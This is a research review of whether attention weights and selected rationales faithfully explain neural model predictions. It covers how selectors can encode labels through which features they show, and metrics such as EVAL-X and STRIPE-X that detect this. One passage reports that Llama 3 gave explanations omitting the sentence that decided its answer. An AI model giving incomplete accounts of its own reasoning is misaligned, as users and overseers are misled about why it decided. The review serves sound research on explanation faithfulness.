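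Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. They retrained the models with fixed weights that counted every hidden state equally, then compared F1 scores. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases the model finds. Equal weights cut F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on business and world news. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news datasets because weights that a model hardly needs are a poor test of whether weights explain anything. This weakens the most striking figure in the original study, which found that attention agreed least with gradients on 20 Newsgroups, because attention made almost no difference to performance on that dataset.

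They also retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. The weights stayed fairly stable on SST but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so finding different weights for those patients is less surprising.

Their main experiment trained a complete second model to copy the first model's predictions while using different attention weights:

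loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

A larger λ pushes the weights further apart and allows less accurate copying. The second model had to produce the weights for every text with one set of parameters, so it could not fit a separate solution to each.

| Dataset | F1, original | F1, second model | Divergence of weights (maximum about 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
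| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.405 |

Models with very different heatmaps can therefore perform the task equally well. With a larger λ on IMDB, the divergence reached 0.615 and F1 was still 0.905. On diabetes, F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. For the same change in predictions, the second models' weights diverged less than those Jain and Wallace found one text at a time, so the original method exaggerated how easily attention can change. But on several tasks, training for accuracy alone left the weights largely undetermined.

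Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the alternative weights were as useful as the originals. They built a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours and combines the results using weights from another model. On IMDB, this network scored 0.905 with the original BiLSTM's weights, 0.888 when it learned its own weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The pattern was the same on SST and diabetes, but on anemia the alternative weights worked as well as the originals.

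This result shows that ordinary attention weights contain information about which words matter for the task. It does not show that the BiLSTM used those words in those proportions, because the test measures how well the weights work in a different network. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the second models should concern anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation of a decision. They conclude that the answer depends on whether people want plausible explanations or faithful ones.

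Part of the dispute disappears if we take attention weights to describe hidden states rather than words. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) grouped hidden states by their attention rank and estimated how much information each group carried about the model's output. In a BiLSTM with additive attention, hidden states with higher weights tended to be more informative. Scaled dot-product attention tracked the information less well, and when weights were close together, their order was unreliable. Attention weights can therefore identify informative hidden states without showing which words made them informative.

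### Accurate models that look in the wrong place

On real text, nobody knows which words a model should attend to. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) uses a task where the answer is known. Each input has several segments, such as nine small pictures. One segment, the foreground, determines the label, and the rest are background. A focus network scores each segment, softmax turns the scores into weights, and a classification network receives only the weighted average. The training data includes the labels but doesn't mark which segment is the foreground. The researchers counted how often the focus network gave the foreground its highest score.

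They trained models on simple two-dimensional data that reached 100 percent accuracy but focused correctly only about 67 to 70 percent of the time. They found this happening in three ways:

- **The focus network ignores one class.** With three classes, it picked out the foreground for two of them and favoured the background for the third. The classification network learned that a background-like average meant the third class. A perfect solution existed, but training did not find it.
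- **The focus network is too simple.** No straight line could separate foreground from background, so correct focus was impossible. The classification network learned to compensate for the errors.
- **The classification network is too powerful.** It learned to read the label from an almost equal mixture of all the segments before the focus network had learned where to look.

An attention heatmap might show a patch of blue sky as the reason for the label "dog". The sky would have helped the classifier, but only because of what the classifier had learned to associate with the lack of a clear foreground. Selectors that pass on only part of the input can use the same kind of signal.

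### Does sparse attention help?

Pandey and colleagues found that when an accurate model focused on the wrong segment, its attention was usually spread over many segments. Forcing the model to concentrate on a few might make it choose the right one, so they tested several ways to do this.

Sparsemax is an alternative to softmax that can set weights to exactly zero. It computes the non-negative weights summing to one that are closest to the raw scores. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while sparsemax gives 1, 0 and 0. Spherical softmax divides each squared score by the sum of the squares, giving 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Another method keeps softmax but adds a penalty on entropy, which is high when the weights are spread out. Hard attention passes a single segment to the classifier.

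The researchers compared these methods on nine-picture inputs made from CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. The foreground was a car, a plane or a bird. The researchers averaged either the raw pictures or the features the focus network computed from them.

| Method | Accuracy, raw pictures | Correct focus, raw pictures | Accuracy, features | Correct focus, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
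| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 95.1% | 86.2% |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 94.8% | 80.0% | 95.4% | 83.6% |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 95.1% | 91.3% |
| Hard attention | 92.1% | 87.6% | 74.5% | 86.5% |

With raw pictures, sparsemax and spherical softmax clearly improved the explanation, raising focus by more than 11 percentage points without reducing accuracy. But sparsemax lost its advantage when the model averaged features. On a separate synthetic dataset, sparsemax focused correctly 77.1 percent of the time with raw inputs, compared with 77.8 percent for ordinary softmax, and spherical softmax did worse than both.

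Sparsity does not seem to explain the gains. The entropy penalty made the weights more concentrated without improving focus on the pictures. Spherical softmax on features improved focus by about five points, even though its weights were slightly more spread out than those of ordinary softmax. The form of the weighting function probably affects how the two networks learn together, as well as how many segments receive weight.

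Sparse attention also doesn't solve the problem of mixed context. The focus network in this task scores each segment separately, but in a BiLSTM, a single hidden state with a weight of 1 could still contain information from the whole sentence.

### Attention in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use attention at every layer. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) describe the mechanism in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*. Each token's hidden state produces a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To update a token, the network multiplies its query by every token's key, scales the results and applies softmax to get the attention weights. These weights determine how much of each token's value goes into the updated token's new state. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its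 own parameters, and the layer combines their outputs. A residual connection also carries each token's old state past the attention step.

A transformer has no single attention weight for a word. BERT-base, a widely used text model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For a 20-token sentence, each head computes 400 weights, or 57,600 in all. After the first layer, each token's hidden state already contains information from other tokens, so in every later layer, as in BiLSTMs, the weight on a token doesn't show how much the model relied on that token alone.

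*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews how researchers moved from looking at attention weights to removing heads and measuring what changed. One study tested BERT's 144 heads this way and found that most contributed little, and that the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important. Another found that heads attending strongly to neighbouring words were among the least important, while heads that picked out rare words mattered more despite lower average weights. Removing heads can also mislead, because if two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little and both look unimportant.

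A more direct test is to increase the attention that certain words receive. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, did this for function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas. They had reason to think these tokens matter, because replacing prepositions in one model, OPT-1.3B, often hurt predictions more than replacing the same number of content words, and adding commas near clause boundaries helped several models. They added a constant to the tokens' scores before softmax, in every layer and head, and confirmed that attention to those tokens rose by 16 to 24 percent.

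GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model did not get significantly better at using earlier context, and a three-billion-parameter LLaMA model got worse. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got slightly worse at longer ones, so the overall effect was about zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that the tokens help through the information in their hidden states, not through how much attention they receive.

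The experiment shows that increasing attention to a useful token does not necessarily make it more useful. It is weaker evidence about the attention weights a model learns on its own, because adding the same constant in every head could disrupt some heads while helping others. The models were small, the LLaMA results came from only two random seeds, and the researchers confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions away.

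A second argument in the paper is less convincing. The researchers measured how quickly attention fades with distance and how well models recall a fact from earlier in a text, and reported that the rate of fading does not predict recall. But at a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B, whose attention faded least, recalled the right fact in 84.0 percent of trials. The smaller LLaMA model, whose attention faded more, did so in 58.5 percent, and GPT-2, whose attention faded most, in 10.0 percent. One would expect that order if attention did matter, although GPT-2 is also a much smaller model.

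### Reading explanations out of a transformer's attention

Some researchers combine the weights with other evidence. Eggen and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, discard the negative gradients, and average over layers and heads. They then divide credit among the tokens using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each player adds to every possible team. In the simplest of their three versions, the value of a team of tokens is the sum of its members' individual scores, so each token's Shapley value is just its own score. They note that the results are faithful to the model only as far as this simplified game resembles it.

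Another approach is to learn how to interpret the weights. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a small network called ExpNet to predict which words people would mark as reasons. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer. Each of the layer's 12 heads provides two weights, one from BERT's classification token to the given token and one in the opposite direction. BERT's parameters stay fixed, so training ExpNet cannot change BERT's accuracy.

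ExpNet learned from two tasks and explained a third. Its F1 for matching human highlights was 0.398 on sentiment, 0.468 on grammatical errors and 0.473 on hate speech. Plain averaged attention scored 0.327, 0.353 and 0.362, and the best established method on each task scored 0.350, 0.356 and 0.396. The grammar scores need some caution because marking words at random scored 0.387, higher than all twelve established methods. A language model generated the training highlights for sentiment and grammar, though people annotated the test sets.

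These scores measure plausibility, not whether BERT relied on the highlighted words. Mihaila defends this choice partly because faithfulness tests have serious flaws: deleting words creates unnatural text, and a network can often compensate for a missing word in other ways.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tried to deal with such flaws by comparing each explanation with random ones. Their test keeps the 20 percent of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, removes or replaces the others, and measures how much of the prediction survives:

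share retained = (output with kept tokens − output with no text) / (original output − output with no text)

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 when there is no text. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so these words retain 0.22 of the 0.28 rise, or 79 percent. The test then compares the chosen words with 50 random sets of the same size, and they beat 92 percent of the sets. Replacing the other words with words from other texts, instead of deleting them, gives a score of 0.61. The share retained then falls to 39 percent, and the chosen words beat only 68 percent of the random sets.

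Across seven language models and four English tasks, attention averaged over all layers and heads usually beat random selection, but results varied widely. With deletion, attention's win rate was 94.9 percent for one Qwen model on IMDB reviews. For a small LLaMA model judging whether one sentence follows from another, it was 86.4 percent with deletion but 42.6 percent, worse than chance, with replacement. The choice between deletion and replacement changed whether attention passed a 55 percent threshold in 5 of 28 comparisons.

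Gradients did worse than attention in many of these tests. Of the 56 deletion results, 18 were worse than random, and 14 of those came from gradients, which often ranked words such as "a" highest. Jain and Wallace had judged attention partly by its agreement with gradients, so low agreement may sometimes reflect a fault in the gradients. However, their models were different from the ones in these tests, and leave-one-out importance had also disagreed with attention in BiLSTMs.

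Basu and Chakraborty also compared the faithfulness of explanations from three of the models with how closely they matched human highlights. Closer matches did no better on the faithfulness test, with correlations below 0.04 in absolute value, though the samples were too small to rule out a weak relationship. Teaching a network such as ExpNet to match human highlights may therefore make a transformer's attention more convincing without making the resulting explanations more faithful.

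## How can a selected part of the input carry the answer in code?

Attention weights are hard to interpret partly because every word can still influence the prediction, whatever its weight. A selector removes most of the words before the predictor receives the input, but its choice of which words to keep can itself encode the answer.

### The selector and the predictor

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, the selector reads a review in both directions and gives each word a probability of being kept. It then draws a random selection using those probabilities. The predictor reads only the kept words and outputs a rating from 0 to 1. Training minimises the average, over many such draws, of

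cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × words kept + λ₂ × switches

A switch is any point where a kept word stands next to a dropped one. The first penalty favours short rationales, and the second favours whole phrases over scattered words. Take the review "The acting is wooden and the story drags, but the photography is lovely." Keeping "acting is wooden" gives three words and two switches, while keeping only "wooden" and "drags" gives two words and four switches. The researchers set λ₂ to twice λ₁ when they tested the quality of the rationales, so the total penalty is 7λ₁ for the phrase and 10λ₁ for the two separate words.

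Keeping or dropping a word is a yes-or-no choice, which training cannot adjust in small steps. The training procedure therefore draws a few selections for each review, computes the loss for each, and adjusts the selector's probabilities to make low-loss selections more likely. The selector learns to favor selections that lower the predictor's error, regardless of why they do.

The researchers tested the design on beer reviews with separate ratings for three aspects: appearance, smell and palate. For about 1,000 of the reviews, people had marked which aspect each sentence discussed. When the model predicted the rating for appearance, 96.3 percent of the words it kept came from sentences about appearance. The figures for smell and palate were 95.1 and 80.2 percent. An attention model that kept about as many words scored 80.6, 88.4 and 65.3 percent on the same three aspects. The selector was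 good at finding sentences about the right aspect, but the test could not show whether it kept the right words within those sentences, or how the predictor used them.

The design is appealing because the predictor never sees the dropped words. They can affect the prediction indirectly, though, by influencing which words the selector keeps. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still describes the design as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification, which is true only of the predictor considered on its own.

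### A code for exclusive-or

In the exclusive-or task, Y is 1 when two random bits, X₁ and X₂, differ, and 0 when they match. A predictor that sees only one bit, chosen without looking at either bit's value, can reach only 50 percent accuracy. But a selector that reads both bits can show X₁ whenever Y is 0 and X₂ whenever Y is 1, so the predictor can tell Y from which bit it is shown.

| X₁ | X₂ | Y | What the predictor receives |
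|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | X₁ = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | X₂ = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | X₂ = 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | X₁ = 1 |

The predictor is right every time using only which position is filled, so the value of the visible bit does not explain the answer. A user would see "X₁ = 0" as the reason for one answer of 0 and "X₁ = 1" as the reason for another answer of 0.

The training objective can favor this code over every honest explanation. With a penalty of λ per bit, the lowest total loss for an honest explanation is 2λ or 0.5, whichever is smaller. The code's loss is λ, which is lower than both when λ is between 0 and 0.5. Another code shows nothing when Y is 0 and one bit when Y is 1. Its average loss is 0.5λ, which is lower than that of any honest explanation for any λ between 0 and 1. The length penalty is meant to keep explanations readable, but here it rewards using a code.

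Such a code can arise without anyone designing it. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) points out that joint training can create a correlation between the selected text and the label even when the two are unrelated in the original data. Suppose commas are equally common in good and bad reviews, but early in training the selector happens to keep them slightly more often in bad ones. In the selected text, a comma is now weak evidence of a bad review, and the predictor learns to use it because doing so lowers the training loss. Keeping commas in bad reviews then lowers the loss further, so the selector does it more often.

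### Degenerate rationales in beer reviews

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) uses the term "degeneration" for rationales that encode the label in trivial details such as punctuation or position. Its simplest example is a selector that keeps the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other.

The researchers looked for degeneration by training the 2016 design on passages about the appearance of beers. They penalised rationales with more than three pieces or more than 20 percent of the words. The selector tended to keep colour words. One positive passage praised a beer's "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", but the rationale was "dark-brown/black color". For a negative passage that compared the beer to swamp water, the selector kept "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and the word "no" twice. Most passages begin with the beer's colour, so the researchers suspect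 that the selector used some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one.

The colour words are only a clue, since reviewers might really prefer some colours to others. Encoding doesn't always preserve accuracy. Predictions from the rationales were 76.4 percent accurate, compared with 82.3 percent for a model given the whole passage. The researchers think the two networks had developed a code that fitted the training reviews but did not carry over to new ones.

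Another experiment gives stronger evidence. On a balanced set of similar passages, an extra network was trained to predict the label from the words left out of the rationales, which averaged eight words. If a rationale contains the important evidence, this network should do badly. The experiment also included a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then uses that label to choose words, which makes encoding easier.

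| How the words were chosen | Accuracy from kept words | Accuracy from dropped words |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| 2016 design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Selector given the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |

A model given the full input scored 87.1 percent, so the selector with the predicted label appeared to explain itself with almost no loss of accuracy. But removing its rationale hurt the extra network's performance less than removing random words did. The words it kept seem to have contained less evidence than random ones, yet its predictor did almost 13 points better with them. Both results would be explained if the selector's choice of words carried the answer to the predictor in code.

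The original 2016 design showed no such pattern on these passages, since removing its rationales hurt the extra network more than removing random words did. The pattern was also absent in a second task, identifying the relation between two things named in a sentence. Accuracy from the dropped words was 56.6 percent with the label-aware selector and 64.9 percent with random selection.

### Why one feature can be enough

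In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved that the joint objective rewards codes of this kind most. Their analysis covers two popular methods, L2X (2018) and INVASE (2019), which work on tables and images as well as text. People use these methods to find which features matter in a dataset or to a trained black-box model. Once trained, the selector can explain a new case in a single step, unlike LIME.

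Both methods train a selector and a predictor together to maximise the average of

log q(y | selected features) − λR(s)

Here s records which features the selector chose, q is the probability the predictor gives to the correct label y, and R is a penalty that grows with the number of selected features. The predictor receives the full list of features, with a placeholder such as zero in place of each unselected one. INVASE randomly keeps or drops each feature separately. L2X does not use R and instead keeps at most k features, where the user sets k in advance.

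Suppose the input fully determines the class, and there are no more classes than features. The first lemma states that, at the optimum of the penalised objective, the selector chooses at most one feature for each case. The idea of the proof is a construction:

1. The selector reads the whole input and works out the class.
2. It selects the first feature for class 1, the second feature for class 2, and so on. There are enough features to give each class its own.
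3. The predictor learns which position stands for which class, and is always right.
4. No other selection can predict better, and any selection with more features pays a larger penalty.

Selecting even a few parts of the input can allow enough different patterns to encode the answer. An image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Selecting at most one pixel gives 785 patterns, and ten are enough to identify the digit. Selecting at most two gives 307,721. Jethani and colleagues extend the argument to data where the input does not fully determine the class. Each pattern can then stand for a different set of class probabilities, so the selector can also encode how uncertain the answer is.

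The lemma's perfect optimum requires a selector powerful enough to classify the input by itself and training that finds the code. L2X came close on MNIST, where its predictor identified 96.0 percent of the digits from a single pixel per image, compared with 97.8 percent for a network that saw all 784 pixels. Judged only by accuracy and explanation length, L2X almost eliminated the trade-off between a short explanation and a correct prediction.

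### Features that decide which other features matter

A second lemma concerns a failure that is harder to notice. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood measure of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. Troponin therefore matters for every patient, but only because it determines which image to consult. The researchers call a feature with this role a control flow feature.

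Suppose the label follows a decision tree, and each leaf of the tree uses a different set of features. According to the lemma, the best selector under the joint objective leaves out any feature that only decides which branch to take. The proof compares a selector that shows the troponin result and the relevant image with one that shows only the image. The predictor can infer the branch from which image is shown, so it does equally well with either selector. The second selector has a smaller penalty because it shows fewer features.

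Unlike the single pixel, the image in this example is real evidence, and the predictor uses its content. A doctor who saw the explanation would have little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Jethani and colleagues tested this on artificial data with eleven random features. The sign of the eleventh decided which of two groups of features determined the label, so a complete explanation would always include it. Across three versions of the task, INVASE selected the eleventh feature in 37.6 to 47.2 percent of cases and L2X in 24.3 to 61.5 percent, although both rates should be zero according to the lemma. The researchers think INVASE had not fully optimised its objective, and L2X sometimes had room for the feature because it does not penalise a larger k.

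*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes another way to hide such a feature, using the placeholder. Suppose a café's profit depends on sales of hot drinks on cold days and iced drinks on warm days. The selector can show the temperature on cold days and replace it with zero on warm days. The predictor learns that zero means warm, so the explanation can omit the temperature on every warm day with no loss of accuracy.

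Jethani and colleagues prove that a jointly trained model can hide a feature that controls the others at least as often as that feature takes its most common value. On artificial data like theirs, the eleventh feature plays this role and is positive half the time, so the model can hide it in half the cases. INVASE identified it about 51 percent of the time and L2X about 58 percent. INVASE found between 83 and 90 percent of all the relevant features. That figure rose to at least 99.8 percent when the researchers corrected its mistakes on the eleventh feature by hand, so that feature accounted for almost everything INVASE had missed.

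### Testing selections with EVAL-X

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a separate network that predicts the label from any subset of the features. During its training, each feature has a 50% chance of being kept. The pattern of kept features is therefore unrelated to the label, and EVAL-X can learn only from their values. If training succeeds completely, it gives the true probability of each label given the values of any subset of features. The researchers then give it the features the selector chose and measure its accuracy.

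On the exclusive-or code, EVAL-X would receive "X₁ = 0", and it has learned that both answers are equally likely given that input. Its accuracy would be 50 percent, compared with 100 percent for the original predictor.

| Method on MNIST | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |

With ten digits, 11.4 percent accuracy is close to guessing. In detecting an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X's own predictor was 75.0 percent accurate, and EVAL-X was 54.0 percent accurate on the same selections. About half of those X-rays showed the condition, so 54.0 percent is also close to guessing.

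The way the researchers chose each method's settings may have encouraged codes. They picked the setting that selected the fewest features while keeping accuracy within 5 percent of a network that saw the full input, and a compact code does very well by that standard. But practitioners would naturally choose the same way, since people generally want the shortest explanation that still predicts well.

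The exact EVAL-X figures need some caution, because some of its failures may come from unfamiliar inputs. Coin flips leave about 392 of the 784 pixels in a typical training image, so EVAL-X would almost never have been trained on a single pixel. This hardly matters for L2X, because the brightness of one pixel could not identify ten digits with 96 percent accuracy. It may matter more for INVASE. Jethani and colleagues observed that INVASE chose much the same pixels for every digit, so its choices could encode less about the digit than L2X's could.

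EVAL-X was checked on the artificial data against separate models, each trained on one of the 2,048 possible subsets of the eleven features. The comparison used AUROC, a measure of how well predictions rank cases, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. EVAL-X scored at most 0.027 lower than the separate models. The same check would be impossible for images with 784 pixels, because there are too many subsets to train a model for each.

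### Why retraining on the selections misses the code

Training the evaluator on the selections themselves avoids unfamiliar inputs. Jethani and colleagues say that an existing test, ROAR, works this way. But the new evaluator is trained on the same code as the original predictor, along with the correct labels, so it can learn the code just as easily. On the exclusive-or code, it would reach 100 percent accuracy and the explanation would pass.

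*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) describes ROAR differently, as a test that an explanation does well on if the label is hard to predict after the selected features are removed. The paper shows that this version can also miss encoding, using an example with three fair bits, a, b and c. The label copies a with 90 percent probability when c is 1, and copies b with 90 percent probability when c is 0. The explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c.

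Removing the explanation leaves c and the bit that the label ignored. Neither helps predict the label without the missing bit, so the explanation gets the best possible score. Yet the user never sees c, which determined what to show.

### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues replace these separate examples with one definition. An explanation contains two pieces of information: which features the selector chose, and what values those features have. The explanation encodes if the choice adds information about the label that the values do not already give. In symbols, a method encodes if, for some set of explanations that has a positive probability of occurring,

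P(y | these values, and the selector chose these features) ≠ P(y | these values)

Statisticians call this conditional dependence. The label and the selector's choice remain related even after we fix the values on display.

In the exclusive-or task, if X₁ is 0, Y has a 50 percent chance of being 1. If the selector also chose to show X₁, that chance falls to zero. In the three-bit example, if a is 1, the label has a 70 percent chance of being 1. If the selector also chose to show a, then c must be 1, and the chance rises to 90 percent. The same definition therefore covers arbitrary signals and hidden control flow features.

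A method encodes only if the visible values leave some doubt about what the selector would choose and the choice carries information about the label. A method that always shows the same features cannot encode, because its choice never varies. A method whose choice depends only on irrelevant noise does not encode either. In the three-bit example, showing c together with a or b also avoids encoding, because the visible value of c determines the selection. Puli and colleagues describe explanations that do not encode as "what you see is what you get".

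Such an explanation can still be useless, because the definition rules out hidden information but does not require the visible information to be enough. A method that always gave a patient's hair colour as the reason for a diagnosis of pneumonia would satisfy the definition.

It also catches rationales that look sensible. For example, a reviewer might write that they had a terrible day and then saw a film that was "not great". A selector could use "not great" to classify the review as negative, then display "terrible" because that word is more strongly associated with negative reviews. The rationale would be plausible, but "terrible" describes the reviewer's day.

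Attention can encode the answer in the same way. Puli and colleagues construct a small attention network that predicts as well as possible on its task, but a third token determines which of two other tokens gets the highest attention weight. Someone who reads only the top-weighted token never sees the third token, which determined that choice.

### Scoring explanations for encoding

If explanations can be any length, one with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. If their length is limited, that score may be unattainable, and an explanation that encodes can score highest.

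In the three-bit example, suppose each explanation may contain only one bit and is scored by the average log probability that EVAL-X gives to the correct label. Perfect predictions score 0, and 50/50 guesses score −0.69. An explanation that always shows c scores −0.69, and one that always shows a scores −0.61. The explanation that switches between a and b scores −0.44, even though it hides c. Choosing the short explanation with the best EVAL-X score would therefore select one that encodes.

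Puli and colleagues propose a score called STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × amount of encoding

The amount of encoding is the average mutual information between the label and the selector's choice, given the visible values. It is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. Puli and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, an explanation that does not encode scores higher than one that does. They also prove that an explanation without encoding cannot score below a fixed threshold, so a lower score is a sign of encoding. The threshold is −0.69 when there are two equally common labels.

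With α set to 20, as in the paper's experiments, the exclusive-or code would score about −14.6, and honestly showing one bit would score −0.69.

The score was tested on images made of two photographs beside patches of colour. Each photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the colour determined which photograph set the label.

| What the explanation shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
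| The colour and the relevant photograph | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower photograph | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The relevant photograph without the colour | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best matches the predicted label | Yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The upper or lower colour patch, as a code for the label | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X scored two of the encoding explanations higher than the one that always showed the lower photograph. STRIPE-X ranked both non-encoding explanations highest. The test conditions were favourable because the researchers had built all of these explanations and chose an α that separated the known cases.

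### Explanations from a language model

Puli and colleagues then applied the score to Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. They generated 10,000 short film reviews, each with one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film. A second sentence was either an ending or an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked Llama 3 to identify the sentiment towards the film and select words that explained it. They told the model to select as few words as possible but to include every word it had looked at.

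One review described the day as resplendent and the film as hollow, and Llama 3 gave "hollow" as its explanation. When the second sentence reversed the adjectives, the model gave "resplendent" instead. It had evidently used the second sentence to decide which adjective applied to the film, but its explanation left that sentence out. The same thing happened in more than 70 percent of the reviews.

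The STRIPE-X score for the five most common kinds of selection was −2.78, well below the threshold of −0.69, but it depends heavily on α. The EVAL-X part of the score was −0.497 and the estimated amount of encoding was only 0.114, so the score would have stayed above the threshold for any α below about 1.7. With α at 20, an error of 0.01 in the encoding estimate could push an explanation with the same EVAL-X score and no encoding below the threshold. The missing sentences are better evidence because anyone can check them against the reviews.

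Puli and colleagues had to fine-tune two more language models on thousands of Llama 3's explanations to calculate the score. The score describes those explanations as a group, so a user cannot tell from it whether a particular explanation encodes.

Llama 3's omissions probably have a different cause from L2X's single pixels. Nobody trained Llama 3 together with a predictor that read its selected words, so the two could not have developed a code. The request for as few words as possible may also have conflicted with the request to include everything relevant. But the effect on the user is similar, because someone who sees only the word "hollow" cannot know that another sentence could have reversed the verdict.

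## Can the selector and the predictor be kept from signalling to each other?

The selector can signal the answer to the predictor only if its choices vary with the answer and the predictor has learned what they mean. Most remedies try to stop the predictor from learning this, either by not training it on the selector's choices or by making those choices unreliable as signals.

Researchers usually judge these remedies by F1, which here measures how much a rationale overlaps with the words that people marked as reasons. This overlap is a measure of plausibility, so a higher score does not prove that the selector and the predictor have stopped signalling to each other.

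### Training the predictor on random selections

In REAL-X, a method from Jethani and colleagues, the predictor trains on random subsets of the features, as EVAL-X does. The selector then learns to choose a few features from which this predictor predicts well. The predictor never trains on the selector's choices, so it cannot learn a code from them. In the exclusive-or task, the selector therefore gains nothing by showing only one bit.

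On MNIST, REAL-X's predictor was 93.8 percent accurate, compared with 97.8 percent for a network that saw every pixel. EVAL-X was 86.7 percent accurate on the same selections, far above its 11.4 percent on L2X's single pixels. The researchers also built a jointly trained control with REAL-X's optimisation method and length penalty. The control's predictor was 92.8 percent accurate, but EVAL-X was only 56.9 percent accurate on the control's selections. Separate training therefore did not reduce the predictor's accuracy relative to joint training. The four-point drop from the full network came from keeping the explanation short.

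The gap between 93.8 and 86.7 percent suggests that some signalling may remain. REAL-X's predictor and EVAL-X train in the same way, so they should give nearly the same results. But the selector trains only against REAL-X's predictor, and it may learn to favour selections that this predictor happens to get right.

On the three artificial tasks, where an eleventh feature decides which others matter, REAL-X selected that feature every time. INVASE's own predictor was slightly more accurate than REAL-X's on two of the tasks, but when EVAL-X evaluated the selections, REAL-X scored higher on both.

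| Task | REAL-X, own predictor | INVASE, own predictor | REAL-X, EVAL-X | INVASE, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.1% | 71.3% | 68.6% | 66.8% |
| 2 | 71.5% | 71.4% | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 80.6% | 79.3% | 78.8% |

REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE: 2.6 to 10.7 percent of its selections, compared with 1.1 to 3.1 percent. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to requiring the predictor to do well on random selections.

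Two radiologists then ranked the explanations for 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected patches gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, compared with 2.29 for the jointly trained control, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. The ranking shows that REAL-X's patches were useful to a doctor, but it doesn't show how the network reached its diagnosis.

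Even when the selector and predictor are trained separately, the selector can still hide a feature that determines which other feature matters. In the three-bit example from Puli and colleagues, c determines whether the label follows a or b. A perfect REAL-X predictor would have an average loss of 0.33 if the selector showed c and the relevant bit, 0.44 if it showed only the relevant bit, and 0.69 if it showed nothing. With a penalty of λ for each bit shown, showing only the relevant bit gives the lowest total when λ is between about 0.12 and 0.25. In the artificial tasks, the researchers chose λ for accuracy, which gave values of only 0.05 to 0.1.

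### Interlocking

Joint training can also settle on a poor rationale when there is no code at all. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes how this happens. Suppose each review has two sentences, and sentence 1 is the better guide to the rating. Early in training, the selector happens to choose sentence 2, so the predictor learns to read only that one. If the selector then tries sentence 1, the predictor does badly because it has never learned from it. Training pushes the selector back to sentence 2, and the predictor specialises further. The paper calls this interlocking and illustrates it with these losses:

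| Selector's choice | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best possible loss is 1, but once the loss is 2, changing only the selector or only the predictor increases it.

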